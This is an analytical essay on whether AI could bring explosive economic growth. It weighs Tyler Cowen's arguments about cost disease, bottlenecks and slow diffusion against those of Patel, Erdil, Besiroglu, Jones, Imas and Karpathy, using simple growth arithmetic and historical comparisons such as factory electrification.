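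A small industry is easier to double because it can take factories, workers and materials from others. In the April episode, Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5 percent, with phones and other products using most of the rest. AI could double its share a little more than four times before it used all of that capacity. After that, chip production for AI could grow only as fast as manufacturers built new factories, and a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines they need. If AI workers and robots can build those machines and factories, the supply of chips could keep growing by 30 percent a year or more. Otherwise, the slowest supplier will limit how fast the whole supply chain can grow.

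## Cost disease and bottlenecks as limits on growth

When some industries become far more productive and others don't, the others become more expensive and can take a rising share of what people spend. Economists call this cost disease, or the Baumol effect, after the American economist William Baumol. According to *Why AC is cheap but AC repair is a luxury*, an essay from the investment firm a16z, Baumol was trying to explain why so many orchestras, theatres and opera companies were running out of money.

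In his example, the four musicians in a string quartet put in two hours of work in total to play a half-hour piece, the same as 200 years ago. If factory workers have become ten times as productive in that time and earn ten times as much, concert halls have to pay musicians ten times as much too, or they would leave for the factories. If people go to concerts as often as before, concerts keep the same share of total spending. If they want more concerts as well as more goods, workers have to move from factories to orchestras, and the slow industry takes a rising share of jobs and spending. The growth of the whole economy then gradually slows towards that of its slowest part.

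In *Baumol's Diseases*, William Nordhaus looked for this pattern in data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. He found that stagnant industries had become relatively more expensive and that their growing share of the economy had lowered overall productivity growth.

### Half the economy

Cowen began with cost disease when Patel asked why AI wouldn't bring growth of 20 percent or more. He guessed that government consumption makes up 18 percent of the US economy, healthcare almost 20 percent and education 6 or 7. With nonprofits, for which he had no figure, he put the total at "half of the economy". He expects these sectors to adopt AI slowly, and he thinks organisations that fail to use it would take perhaps 30 years to disappear. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, added that the more efficient AI becomes, the more the slow sectors will grow as a share of the economy.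 He still made the same argument a year later, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026).

Half is probably too high, because the categories overlap. A state school belongs to both government and education, and many American hospitals are nonprofits. But a more careful count would still place a large part of the economy in slow-moving sectors.

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. A barber's pay rises because other employers compete for him, but AI could give every barbershop and restaurant 1,000 times as many workers. Patel is right about Baumol's mechanism, because a firm that can buy more labour doesn't have to outbid anyone for it, although an AI barber would also need a robot body.

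Cowen replied with his example of five factors of production, in which the scarcity of the other four limits what abundant intelligence can achieve. He said cost disease is only one instance of this general problem. When Patel asked for specific bottlenecks, Cowen said "Humans" and pointed to the audience.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, after the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. The label isn't quite fair to Cowen, because extra intelligence can become less valuable, as he said, even if there is always something left for it to do. But he did treat the other limits as if extra intelligence could do little about them. Coey (2025) argues that production functions aren't fixed, because when one sector becomes much more productive than another, people have a strong incentive to find substitutes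 for what the slow sector makes. For example, a quartet still needs two hours of labour to play its piece, but recording lets millions of people hear the same performance.

### The number Cowen doesn't give

How much slow sectors hold back the rest of the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution. Cowen's point about scarce inputs concerns the elasticity between inputs such as intelligence and energy. His point about healthcare and government concerns the elasticity between products, which the following example uses.

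Suppose two sectors start with equal shares of spending. One grows by 40 percent a year and the other by 1 percent, and no workers move between them.

| Elasticity of substitution | Average growth over ten years | Growth in the tenth year | Slow sector's share of spending after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 percent | 2 percent | 96 percent |
| 1 | 19 percent | 19 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 26 percent | 32 percent | 16 percent |

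With an elasticity of 1, the economy grows at close to the explosive rate even though half of it barely grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth falls from 17 percent in the first year to 7 percent by the fifth and just above 1 percent by the twentieth. If the slow sector starts with 40 percent of spending instead of half, the ten-year averages rise to 23 percent for an elasticity of 1 and 10 percent for 0.5. The imprecision in Cowen's "half" therefore matters less than the elasticity, which he didn't give.

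Cowen's forecast gives some idea of what that elasticity would have to be. Suppose the slow half of the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year and the other half's output becomes practically unlimited. For the whole economy to average only 2.5 percent growth over 30 years, the elasticity would have to be about 0.17, which would make the two halves very poor substitutes. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same average would require the fast half to grow by only about 3 percent a year. Cost disease alone therefore doesn't lead to half a percentage point, and Cowen must also be assuming either an extremely tight bottleneck or a very modest speed-up in the sectors that use AI well.

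An example Cowen gave Patel comes closer to explaining his estimate that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. He said a drug that might have taken 20 years to arrive could take ten, and would still have to go through clinical trials and regulation at the end. If every innovation arrived ten years sooner, the economy would eventually be ten years ahead of its old path, or about 22 percent larger at 2 percent growth. Spread over 40 years, that adds half a percentage point a year. But this calculation assumes that AI only makes the same inventions arrive sooner, whereas Cowen also imagined AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs. He calls his estimate "very much a guess".

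Nobody else has a good estimate of the elasticity either. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, an episode Patel released on 4 June 2026, Alex Imas said economists don't know how consumer demand would respond. Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. He wants a "Manhattan Project for data" to find out.

### Where displaced workers go

In April 2025, Patel put the cost disease argument to Erdil and Besiroglu. They agreed that fast-growing sectors shrink as a share of output, but Besiroglu said this didn't tell anyone whether the economy would double every two years or every five. For the argument to rule out explosive growth, they said, someone would have to do three things:

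- Name the tasks that would hold growth back, and give their share of output.
- Say how strongly those tasks limit everything else, which means giving an elasticity.
- Count the workers who lose their jobs to AI and can move into the tasks that remain.

Cowen had already done part of the first by naming sectors and a share of the economy. But he saw those sectors as bottlenecks because they will be slow to use AI, while Erdil wanted to know why AI couldn't improve something like healthcare. If Cowen is right, such a sector stops being a bottleneck once its organisations adopt AI.

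The third requirement changes the calculation a great deal. Erdil imagined AI taking over remote work while robots lagged behind. Software engineers would move into physical jobs, which would pay much more than they do today. He claimed that output would rise substantially even if the task with the slowest productivity growth set the pace for the entire economy.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a product requires ten tasks in equal amounts, 100 workers are split evenly among them, and output can't exceed what the slowest task allows. If machines take over five tasks and nobody changes jobs, output doesn't rise, because each remaining task still has ten workers. If the 50 displaced workers move to the other five tasks, each task has 20 workers and output doubles. If machines take over nine tasks, all 100 workers can do the last one and output rises tenfold.

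These are one-off gains, so the effect on growth depends on how long automation takes.

| Tasks automated | Total rise in output | Extra growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 20 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 7 percent a year | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 26 percent a year | 12 percent | 8 percent |

Even under the tightest possible bottleneck, automating half of all tasks over 30 years adds far more than half a percentage point to annual growth. But growth reaches 30 percent only if AI takes over 90 percent of tasks in less than nine years. Once automation stops, growth falls back to the rate the remaining tasks allow.

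A weaker bottleneck gives larger gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a formula for the most research an economy could do with unlimited compute, and the same formula works for output in general. If α is the share of tasks that machines do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, with σ below 1, output can rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

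With σ at zero, this gives the doubling and the tenfold rise in the example. With σ at 0.5, automating half of tasks multiplies output by up to four, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by up to a hundred, the same increase that Erdil and Besiroglu considered in their 2023 paper. Moving workers accounts for a factor of ten in that hundredfold rise.

The example is generous to Erdil in several ways. It assumes that:

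- machines do their tasks in any quantity at almost no cost
- displaced workers do their new jobs as well as the people already there
- the remaining tasks need only more labour, and no extra land, equipment or permits
- everyone who loses a job takes another

If displaced workers were only half as productive in their new jobs, automating half of tasks would raise output by 50 percent instead of 100, and automating 90 percent would multiply it by 5.5 instead of 10. Past experience suggests that such a drop in productivity is plausible. The speakers in *What remains scarce after AGI* discussed American telephone operators, whose work companies automated between 1920 and 1940. The operators found other jobs, but at lower pay, and most were underemployed.

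Cowen would probably attack the third assumption. Former programmers could become care workers or electricians, but they couldn't speed up a drug approval unless the regulator hired them or changed its procedures. Moving workers relieves a shortage of labour, but many of Cowen's bottlenecks are rules and decisions. To arrive at half a percentage point, though, he would have to show that such rules govern a very large part of economic output.

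### O-rings and weak links

Cowen's other argument uses the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and the product's value depends on the quality of all of them multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

In Cowen's version, the worst performer determines the overall result. A basketball team's weakest defender can have this effect because opponents can keep attacking him. Cowen expects humans to become the worst performers wherever they work with AI, so he expects most of the AI's extra intelligence to go to waste.

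Besiroglu found it funny that people use this model against explosive growth, because multiplying inputs implies fairly weak bottlenecks. If output is the product of two inputs and one grows a thousandfold, output grows a thousandfold even if the other never changes.

Besiroglu and Cowen are describing different models. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of each step in a job, and quality can't exceed 100 percent. If a job has ten steps and a person gets each one right 90 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly and a person does the tenth, the job succeeds 90 percent of the time, 2.6 times as often. A better AI can't raise that rate while a person still does the tenth step. Besiroglu's unlimited growth requires inputs that can themselves grow without limit, such as the number of workers or machines. For quality, Cowen's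 conclusion seems closer to the truth.

Patel then suggested that many humans might contribute nothing, or even do harm, in an organisation designed by AIs. If output is the product of all contributions, a single contribution of zero would reduce it to zero. Besiroglu asked why anyone would keep humans in such a process, and Patel conceded the point. A firm would presumably remove them if it could, but a hospital may be unable to if the law requires a doctor's signature.

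In *What remains scarce after AGI*, the speakers discussed a recent model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that can favour either less automation or more. If AI could do nine tenths of a job, but less well than a person, an employer might automate none of it, because poor work on those parts would spoil the rest. For instance, a client may pay a lawyer mainly to be sure that a contract won't ruin the company. Once AI does its part much better or faster than people can, the same reasoning favours removing people from the last tenth as well.

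Besiroglu also told Patel that Cowen was "not conservative enough" about bottlenecks. He thinks Cowen should take them more seriously, as he and Erdil do when they doubt that better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating. But he draws the opposite conclusion about the economy, because if human labour is the main bottleneck, AI that can flexibly replace workers removes it. They mostly disagree about what the bottleneck is. Besiroglu means a shortage of workers, while Cowen means institutions and people's willingness to change, which more workers might not affect.

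### How long weak links can delay growth

Chad Jones, whose growth model Cowen rejected, has done the most to quantify this argument. With Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he studied what happens when AI automates both production and research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their work as showing that AI could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but that the sectors hardest to improve hold it back. Explosive growth therefore requires full automation. In the formula above with σ at zero, for example, automating 99 percent of tasks raises output at most a hundredfold, but output has no ceiling once machines can do the last 1 percent.

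Jones and Christopher Tonetti developed this into a model of weak links in 2026. In their model, machines improve faster than people, so automating each new task speeds up growth, but the tasks people still do limit total output. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Jones compared production to a chain of 20 links. Even if 17 are infinitely strong, the other three determine how much the chain can hold. He said computer chips have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but he thinks he is perhaps twice as productive, because he still has to decide which data to use and which theory to test.

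The chain analogy leaves out Erdil's point that workers can move between tasks, because strength can't be moved from one link to another. If machines took over 17 of 20 equal tasks and all the workers moved to the last three, output could rise by a factor of nearly seven.

Jones's recent paper, *AI and Our Economic Future*, compares two extremes. In one, AI automates software engineering, then all computer work, and eventually, with better robots, everything people do, at which point growth explodes. In the other, AI is the latest in a series of great inventions, after electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors. Each kept American incomes growing by about 2 percent a year as the gains from earlier inventions ran out. On that view, AI might keep growth from falling below 2 percent.

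His simulations combine the two. New ideas make it possible to automate more tasks, and automation helps people find more ideas. In many of the runs, growth eventually reaches 30 percent a year or more, but it rises so gradually that the increase is barely noticeable for about 75 years.

These results match neither Cowen's view nor Besiroglu's exactly. Cowen had cited Jones to Patel as an expert who didn't predict very rapid growth. The simulations are consistent with that for most of this century, but they then show the growth Cowen rejects. The long delay also depends on the pace of automation, which Jones and his co-author took from the history of industries such as farming, car manufacturing and retail. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AGI to break with that history, because a single system could take over thousands of tasks at about the same time. Jones seems to allow for this, since he told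 his interviewer that he saw no reason why growth couldn't become significantly faster within 25 years.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a less pessimistic model of weak links. As machines get better at the tasks they already do, those tasks become cheaper and their share of the economy shrinks, as Baumol would expect. But better machines also take over new tasks. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the second effect outweighs the first, because machines improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the earlier ones. Data drives automation in the model, so this result depends on having useful data for the next task. Long-distance driving produces much more of it than calming a frightened patient does.

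*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. It uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task does too, or unless each extra unit of it becomes valuable without limit. If at least one bottleneck could never be automated, human labour would remain necessary even with unlimited compute. The long-run case against explosive growth therefore needs only one such task. A bottleneck that can be automated, but only with a lot of compute, is enough only if compute remains limited.

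### Work that people want people to do

Some services might stay slow even if AI could perform them perfectly, because customers want a human. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Phil Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch AI, discussed whether such services could make up a large part of a rich economy.

Imas uses the term "relational sector" for services in which human involvement is part of what the buyer values. He thinks the usual example, a ballerina, makes the sector look too small. A doctor, for instance, fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. If AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and offer support, and patients would pay more for a person to do those two things, the doctor's job would be relational.

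Imas's evidence in *What will be scarce?* includes an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. He reports that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, compared with 21 percent for one made with AI. Buyers apparently felt that AI work could always be reproduced. But art is a favourable case for his theory because buyers care who made it, which few people do for services such as tax preparation.

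He also relies on a study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri of how spending moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They attribute more than three quarters of the change to people wanting different things as their incomes rose, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If that continues, the two-sector table above may understate how quickly spending moves to the slow sector, because its constant elasticity accounts only for price changes. Imas calls cost disease "a feature, not a bug" because it gives people work in the services that machines can't replace.

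Patel doubted that the sector could stay large. People would spend part of their income on one another's services and part on machine-made goods, but machines building factories for other machines would never buy services from people such as baristas. Much of the money spent on machine-made goods would therefore not return to the human economy.

Trammell's objection was about new products. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago trying to predict the effects of automation. Such a person might expect people to have all the yurts, yoghurt and horses they could want, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented an enormous range of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this to continue, though he said it could go either way. (Erdil and Besiroglu had told Patel much the same when he asked who would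 consume the output of an economy 100 times as large. They thought people would mostly buy new kinds of products.)

Imas accepted the logic. If machines produce new varieties quickly enough and human services don't, he said, labour's share of income could fall to zero. He declined to forecast whether it would, and wanted surveys of how much more people would pay to keep a human in each task. He is more confident in his essay, where he writes that labour's share may fall but relational work will keep it substantial. Trammell also takes this possibility seriously. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he calls the products of such work "human-intrinsic" and warns that it is hasty to conclude that rob

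owners will earn more than workers just from the number and abilities of robots. The main difference is that Imas expects people to tire of machine-made goods, while Trammell expects machines to keep giving them new ones.

That difference has a large effect on growth because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose machine-made goods grow by 40 percent a year and human services by 1 percent. The economy grows by about 5 percent if people spend 90 percent of their money on human services, but by about 38 percent if they spend only 5 percent on them. Imas's future could combine modest measured growth with great material abundance. This would support a low growth forecast like Cowen's, but for a different reason, and growth would stay low even if every hospital and government office used AI well.

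Investment complicates this, because GDP includes new factories and data centres as well as what people consume. A few very rich people might never tire of accumulating capital. They would save more than everyone else, own a growing share of the world's wealth, and spend almost all of it on machines. Imas replied that most people want wealth for pleasure and status, and that past tycoons eventually paid for libraries. Patel wasn't convinced this would hold if people lived much longer or left their fortunes to trusts that kept investing.

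Computing offers some early evidence on whether people run out of uses for what machines provide. Over several decades, the number of transistors in the world rose at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing fell, as Imas would expect of an abundant product. By mid-2026, however, renting an H100 cost more than three years earlier, even though chips were better and far more numerous. For now, demand for this kind of machine work is growing faster than supply, which favours Trammell's view.

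## Slow diffusion and human resistance

Cowen's second argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and countries. He expects AI to become extremely capable but thinks people will take decades to make full use of it. When Patel said that words like "diffusion" and "bottlenecks" didn't bring anything concrete to mind, Cowen replied that people in the Bay Area are the smartest he has met and overvalue intelligence as a result.

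Knowing how to supply clean water hasn't been enough in sub-Saharan Africa, and he thinks rich countries are closer to that position than they like to believe. He expects putting strong AI to use to be one of the things they find hard. He told Patel to sit down with a committee at a mid-tier state university that is planning how to use AI in the curriculum. He said nothing would hold up the committee's report, implying that the delay would come in carrying out the changes. He also expects clinical trials to keep holding up new drugs. Once AI visibly changes the world, he expects opposition from people who can see the benefits but raised their children for a different kind of life.

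Better AI would help with some of these delays more than others. Researchers who test whether a drug prolongs life have to wait to see how long patients live, although AI could spare them many failed trials by choosing better drugs to test. But the university committee could redesign a course in a week if its members wanted to, so that delay depends on incentives, which can change quickly.

In his February 2025 post, Cowen added slow adopters and employees who hate AI. He also rejected the usual ways of putting AI into a growth model, as extra labour, extra capital or higher productivity. He compared AI to Star Trek technology that has fallen into the backyard, which people have to learn to combine with everything else they do. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes a passage from that July in which he lists "human stupidity" among the limiting factors.

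### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen later explained his guess of half a percentage point to Joel Hellermark, the founder of the AI company Sana, in an interview Sana published as *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. Between 1995 and 1998, better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point. Cowen accepts that AI is far better than the technology of the 1990s, but he expects about the same gain because he thinks the limit is how quickly people adopt it.

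One episode is a weak basis for a forecast. It also doesn't show that people adopt technologies at the same pace regardless of how useful they are. A company has a much stronger reason to reorganise for a tool that halves its costs than for one that saves 2 percent.

Cowen told Patel that over 30 to 40 years the extra growth would make an enormous difference and transform the entire world. After 35 years, an economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year is about 19 percent larger than one that grows at 2 percent. The gap is 16 percent after 30 years and 22 percent after 40. For an economy that starts at $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, 19 percent comes to an extra $11 trillion a year. That is enormous, but it hardly transforms the world, because it only means that people reach the income they have in year 35 eight or nine years sooner than they would at 2 percent growth.

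Cowen replies that growth statistics miss much of what new technology does. If AI led to a cure for pancreatic cancer, he told Hellermark, the price of a cure would fall from infinity to some finite sum, and statisticians have no good way to turn that into a growth rate. He expects each year to feel fairly normal, but he thinks people will marvel after 30 years at how much has changed, as they might have between 1895 and 1925. This view is coherent, but it means that his half-point forecast is about measured output and is a poor guide to how much AI will change people's lives.

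He also thinks an extra half point of annual growth would be enough to fix the US budget. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports him saying in a New York keynote that the national debt, then $39 trillion, would settle at a manageable level. If the government ran a deficit of 6 percent of GDP every year and inflation was 2 percent, the debt would settle at about 156 percent of GDP with 2 percent real growth and about 139 percent with 2.5 percent. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, so the true benefit is probably larger, but half a point doesn't remove the problem by itself.

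Cowen gave the same estimate in January 2025 and in May 2026, although AI models had improved a great deal in between. This is consistent with his view that the quality of AI isn't the constraint. He told Hellermark that he would raise the estimate immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI, which he thinks is logically possible but highly unlikely.

### How long earlier technologies took

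Cowen's favourite comparison is electricity, which he says arguably took up to 40 years to spread. He expects AI to be quicker.

The figures for American factories roughly support him. Around 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, electric motors provided about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), and the share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Devine (1983) found that the share was about 78 percent by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

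These numbers fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that people often use to describe how a technology spreads. On such a curve, the ratio of the new technology to the old grows by a constant percentage each year. Going from 5 to 50 percent in 20 years requires the ratio to grow by about 16 percent a year. At that rate, the electric share would be 79 percent in 1929, almost exactly what Devine found.

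Factories were slow to benefit from electricity mostly because of their buildings. A steam engine drove a whole factory through a system of shafts and belts, so owners packed machines close to it in strong buildings of several storeys. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. They saved more when each machine had its own motor, because they could then remove the shafts, put up lighter, cheaper buildings and arrange the machines to suit the work. Productivity growth in US manufacturing rose sharply only after the First World War. David (1989) suggests that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

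*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered a wider range of technologies, estimating how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 inventions over two centuries. The average was 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covered 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, and found an average of 41 years.

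Neither average is a good estimate of how long AI will take to spread in the United States. Most of the countries were far from where the technologies were invented, and many were poor, so the averages largely measure how long a technology takes to reach other countries. They are better evidence for Cowen's point about clean water. Even after a technology arrives, people may use it sparingly. Developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, according to the later paper.

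Diffusion has also sped up. Railways and telegraphs often took many decades to reach a country, while computers, mobile phones and the internet arrived within a few decades and sometimes in less than one. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap in use between countries closed by about 4 percent a year on average, which halves it in 17 years. It closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. On this evidence, the speed of diffusion has already changed a good deal, although Cowen told Patel that slow diffusion is universal and isn't going to change.

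### Four stages of adoption

Most workers in rich countries already have a computer and an internet connection, so AI doesn't need wiring on the scale that electricity did. Patel suggested that firms would need time to find out what AI products are good for. Besiroglu pointed out how fast ChatGPT had grown, and Patel replied that ChatGPT is a purely digital service.

Kevin Bryan, who teaches strategy at the University of Toronto, has a useful way of separating the quick part of adoption from the slow part. He told the economics podcast Justified Posteriors that every technology he knows of goes through four stages:

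1. Individuals use it to do their existing tasks more efficiently.
2. A group or organisation uses it for an existing task.
3. An organisation takes on a new task that the technology has made worthwhile.
4. People take on a new task that also requires suppliers, regulators or others outside the organisation to change.

A student writing an essay with a chatbot and a programmer using a coding assistant are both at the first stage. Bryan said he hadn't come across any large, established organisation that had reached the third stage for anything important. His examples of the fourth stage are barcodes, container shipping and Waymo's driverless cars. He said people could ride in a Waymo ten years ago, but Toronto still doesn't have them.

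He also mentioned the Covid-19 vaccine, which existed in January 2020, and blamed government for all of the delay that followed. This goes too far, since nobody knew in January whether the vaccine worked. The example also counts against the view that institutions can't hurry, because it shows that trials and approvals can go much faster when a government badly wants the result. Vaccines usually take many years to develop and test, but regulators authorised the first ones for Covid-19 before the end of 2020.

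Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks AI is probably as big as the Industrial Revolution, but he doesn't expect explosive growth. In a conversation with the political writer Yascha Mounk, he cited clinical trials and approvals as obstacles, as Cowen did. Mounk recalled that in about 2018 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointed out of a hotel window and said robots would be building homes there in three to five years. That hasn't happened, and even if the robots had arrived, planning rules and neighbours' objections would have limited how many homes they could build.

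### Would a drop-in worker need decades?

Erdil accepts that adoption is slow today. He told Patel that companies have to rearrange their work to benefit from current AI, which may be one reason growth hasn't risen more. But he thinks adoption would speed up with AI that could literally replace a worker, because companies already know how to take on new people, and a newcomer needs perhaps six months to become productive even in a particularly difficult job.

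Six months of training wouldn't hold growth back much. Suppose each experienced worker can train one newcomer at a time. A firm could then double its workforce every six months and multiply it a thousandfold in five years. An AI workforce should grow even faster, because the firm could copy a worker that had already learned the job.

The history of electricity suggests a limit to this argument. The large electric motors that first replaced steam engines were drop-in replacements, and factory owners gained little from them until they rebuilt their factories around electricity. AI workers who only filled human jobs might also leave most of the possible gains unused. But Erdil's forecast depends on the number of workers. An economy with a hundred times as many workers, and the machines for them to use, would produce far more even if no firm reorganised.

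More seriously, onboarding deals only with delays inside firms. A new employee can start work at a drug company within months, but hiring one doesn't shorten a five-year trial. Some jobs also require a person who can hold a licence or be sued. Cowen told Hellermark that legal liability, physical work, persuasion and politics will still need humans.

Hellermark put a version of Erdil's argument to Cowen, saying that AI agents would soon run call centres without anyone having to retrain staff. Cowen agreed that call centres would be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but said they are a small part of the economy and that progress would "creep along sector by sector". Elsewhere, a firm would have to tell its 40-year-old employees that their whole job was about to change, and he thinks managers will avoid this much as they avoid cutting wages. In many cases start-ups will have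 to displace the old firms, which can take a generation.

He accepts that some sectors will run on AI alone, but doesn't expect most of the economy to do so in the next 20 or 30 years. Erdil expects drop-in AI workers around 2045. So they hardly disagree about the next two decades, when, on Erdil's timeline, firms will still have to reorganise around AI that can't fully replace anyone. Erdil's reply would matter much sooner if drop-in workers arrived well before 2045.

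### Opposition and competition between countries

Cowen told Patel that opposition to AI would be a "massive fight" and that he couldn't predict the outcome. By May 2026 he had a clearer idea of who would object. Lichtenberg reports that Cowen expects the main losers to be Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners, and that he thinks people suffer more from losing status than they enjoy gaining it. If he's right, resistance to AI may be more effective than resistance to factory machines was, because lawyers and senior managers have far more say in how institutions run than nineteenth-century weavers did.

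Erdil and Besiroglu think people exaggerate the problem. Erdil said intuitions about regulation come from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, which are useful but nowhere near as valuable as AI that could do most work. Besiroglu added that many Americans own homes or have retirement accounts, which would do enormously better if AI spread widely. He also expects wages to stay high for a while, so he can imagine deep public support. Neither claimed to know how the politics would turn out. Erdil expects countries to differ, with those that let firms use AI freely pulling ahead as the early industrialisers did.

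How much pressure this would put on other countries depends on which one goes first. Suppose one country grows by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world by 2 percent. If it started with a quarter of world output, as the United States roughly does, it would match all other countries combined in four or five years. The United Arab Emirates, Besiroglu's example of a place that might suit AI well, has about half a percent of world output and would need about 22 years. A small country might not manage such growth, since Erdil argues that an AI economy needs global supply chains.

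Erdil finds regulation the strongest argument against explosive growth. He said the world is surprisingly able to agree not to pursue a technology, and he and Patel had human cloning in mind. He thinks agreement is less likely for AI because it breaks fewer taboos, is worth more and matters more for national security. Still, he told Patel that 10 to 20 percent would not be an unreasonable estimate of the chance of effective global regulation. Such rules might be enforced through sanctions against countries that broke them, and they might only slow AI, but by enough to prevent explosive growth.

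Those odds are for a coordinated global effort, but Cowen's argument doesn't depend on one. Thousands of hospitals, licensing boards and universities could each delay AI in their own field without coordinating. Foreign competition would eventually hurt them, but universities and hospitals face much less of it than car makers do. Governments may also restrict AI for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Bryan expects them to treat the most advanced systems like nuclear material and to stop their open sale within two years.

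### Karpathy's two percent

In October 2025, Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. Karpathy goes further than Cowen and doesn't expect AI to raise the growth rate at all.

He told Patel that he had looked for AI in the GDP figures and couldn't find it, and that he couldn't find earlier technologies he considered transformative either, such as computers and mobile phones. Even the iPhone, which people remember as a sudden change, improved and spread gradually. The first model had no App Store and lacked many later features. He thinks many such changes average out into the same exponential growth curve. On this view, an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades, and compilers, search engines and coding assistants are all part of it.

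Karpathy's position was unclear at first. He agreed with Patel that AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend, which would mean a rising growth rate, and said that the curve would become extremely vertical. But when Patel asked whether AI would only keep growth at 2 percent, as the internet had, Karpathy said yes.

Patel objected that true AGI would be "labor itself". He said a new tool makes existing workers more productive, while AGI would be like adding billions of people who could start companies and invent things. Experienced immigrants find their own place in the economy, and he said AI workers would too. Karpathy answered that computers were already labour, since they took over information processing that people used to do, and growth stayed the same. He also thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a fully flexible mind, while he expected systems that could do some things and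 not others. In a call centre, for example, AI might handle 80 percent of the work while people did the rest and supervised teams of five AIs.

Patel offered the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a large change in the growth rate that didn't need a sudden jump in technology. Growth rose from about 0.2 percent a year to 2 percent without any single crucial invention. Karpathy was suspicious of the old records, but said he didn't have strong opinions and was willing to be convinced either way.

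Karpathy is right that growth in rich countries has been remarkably steady. Cowen made the same observation in his February post and admitted that he couldn't fully explain it. But Karpathy's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Cowen's best support for his own estimate is that information technology did raise productivity growth in the late 1990s. Chad Jones's model also suggests that growth has been steady because research effort has grown while ideas have become harder to find. If AI made that effort grow much faster, the same model would predict faster growth.

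The main difficulty is that Karpathy answered a question about AGI by describing something less capable. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the episode, makes this criticism, saying his position partly denies the premise. His forecast of 2 percent growth is reasonable for AI that can do four fifths of a call centre's work, but it doesn't follow for a system that can do everything a person can.

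### Use, intensity and output

By late 2026 there was enough data to compare how many firms use AI, how intensively they use it, and how much more they produce. People often conflate these three measures.

| | What someone measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use | US firms that use AI | 18 to 22 percent in eight months |
| Intensity | Large companies that are scaling AI agents | 27 to 40 percent in a year |
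| Intensity | Coding activity with AI | up by as much as 180 percent |
| Output | Software releases | up 30 percent |
| Output | Companies reporting any effect on profit | 37 percent, unchanged |

The first row comes from a US Census Bureau survey. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) both discuss it. If adoption follows a logistic curve, a rise from 18 to 22 percent of firms in eight months means that the ratio of users to non-users is growing by about 46 percent a year, compared with 16 percent for factory electrification. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI in a little over three years. This supports Cowen's guess that AI will spread faster than electricity.

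But two readings eight months apart are a weak basis for a curve, and the comparison with electricity overstates AI's spread. The electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors. The equivalent for AI would be the share of work that AI does, but a survey of users counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that uses AI agents to do its accounts.

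Large companies are using AI more intensively. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. The agents may still have achieved something. The effect may have grown at companies that already reported one, and competition may have led companies to pass some of their savings on to customers as lower prices.

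Cowen suggested another reason to Hellermark. Someone who used to spend four hours on a memo now finishes it in ten minutes with AI and takes the rest of the time as leisure. The employer pays the same wage for the same memo, so profits and GDP don't change. He believes this hidden gain in leisure is already fairly large. If so, output could rise later without better AI, once managers notice and ask for more memos.

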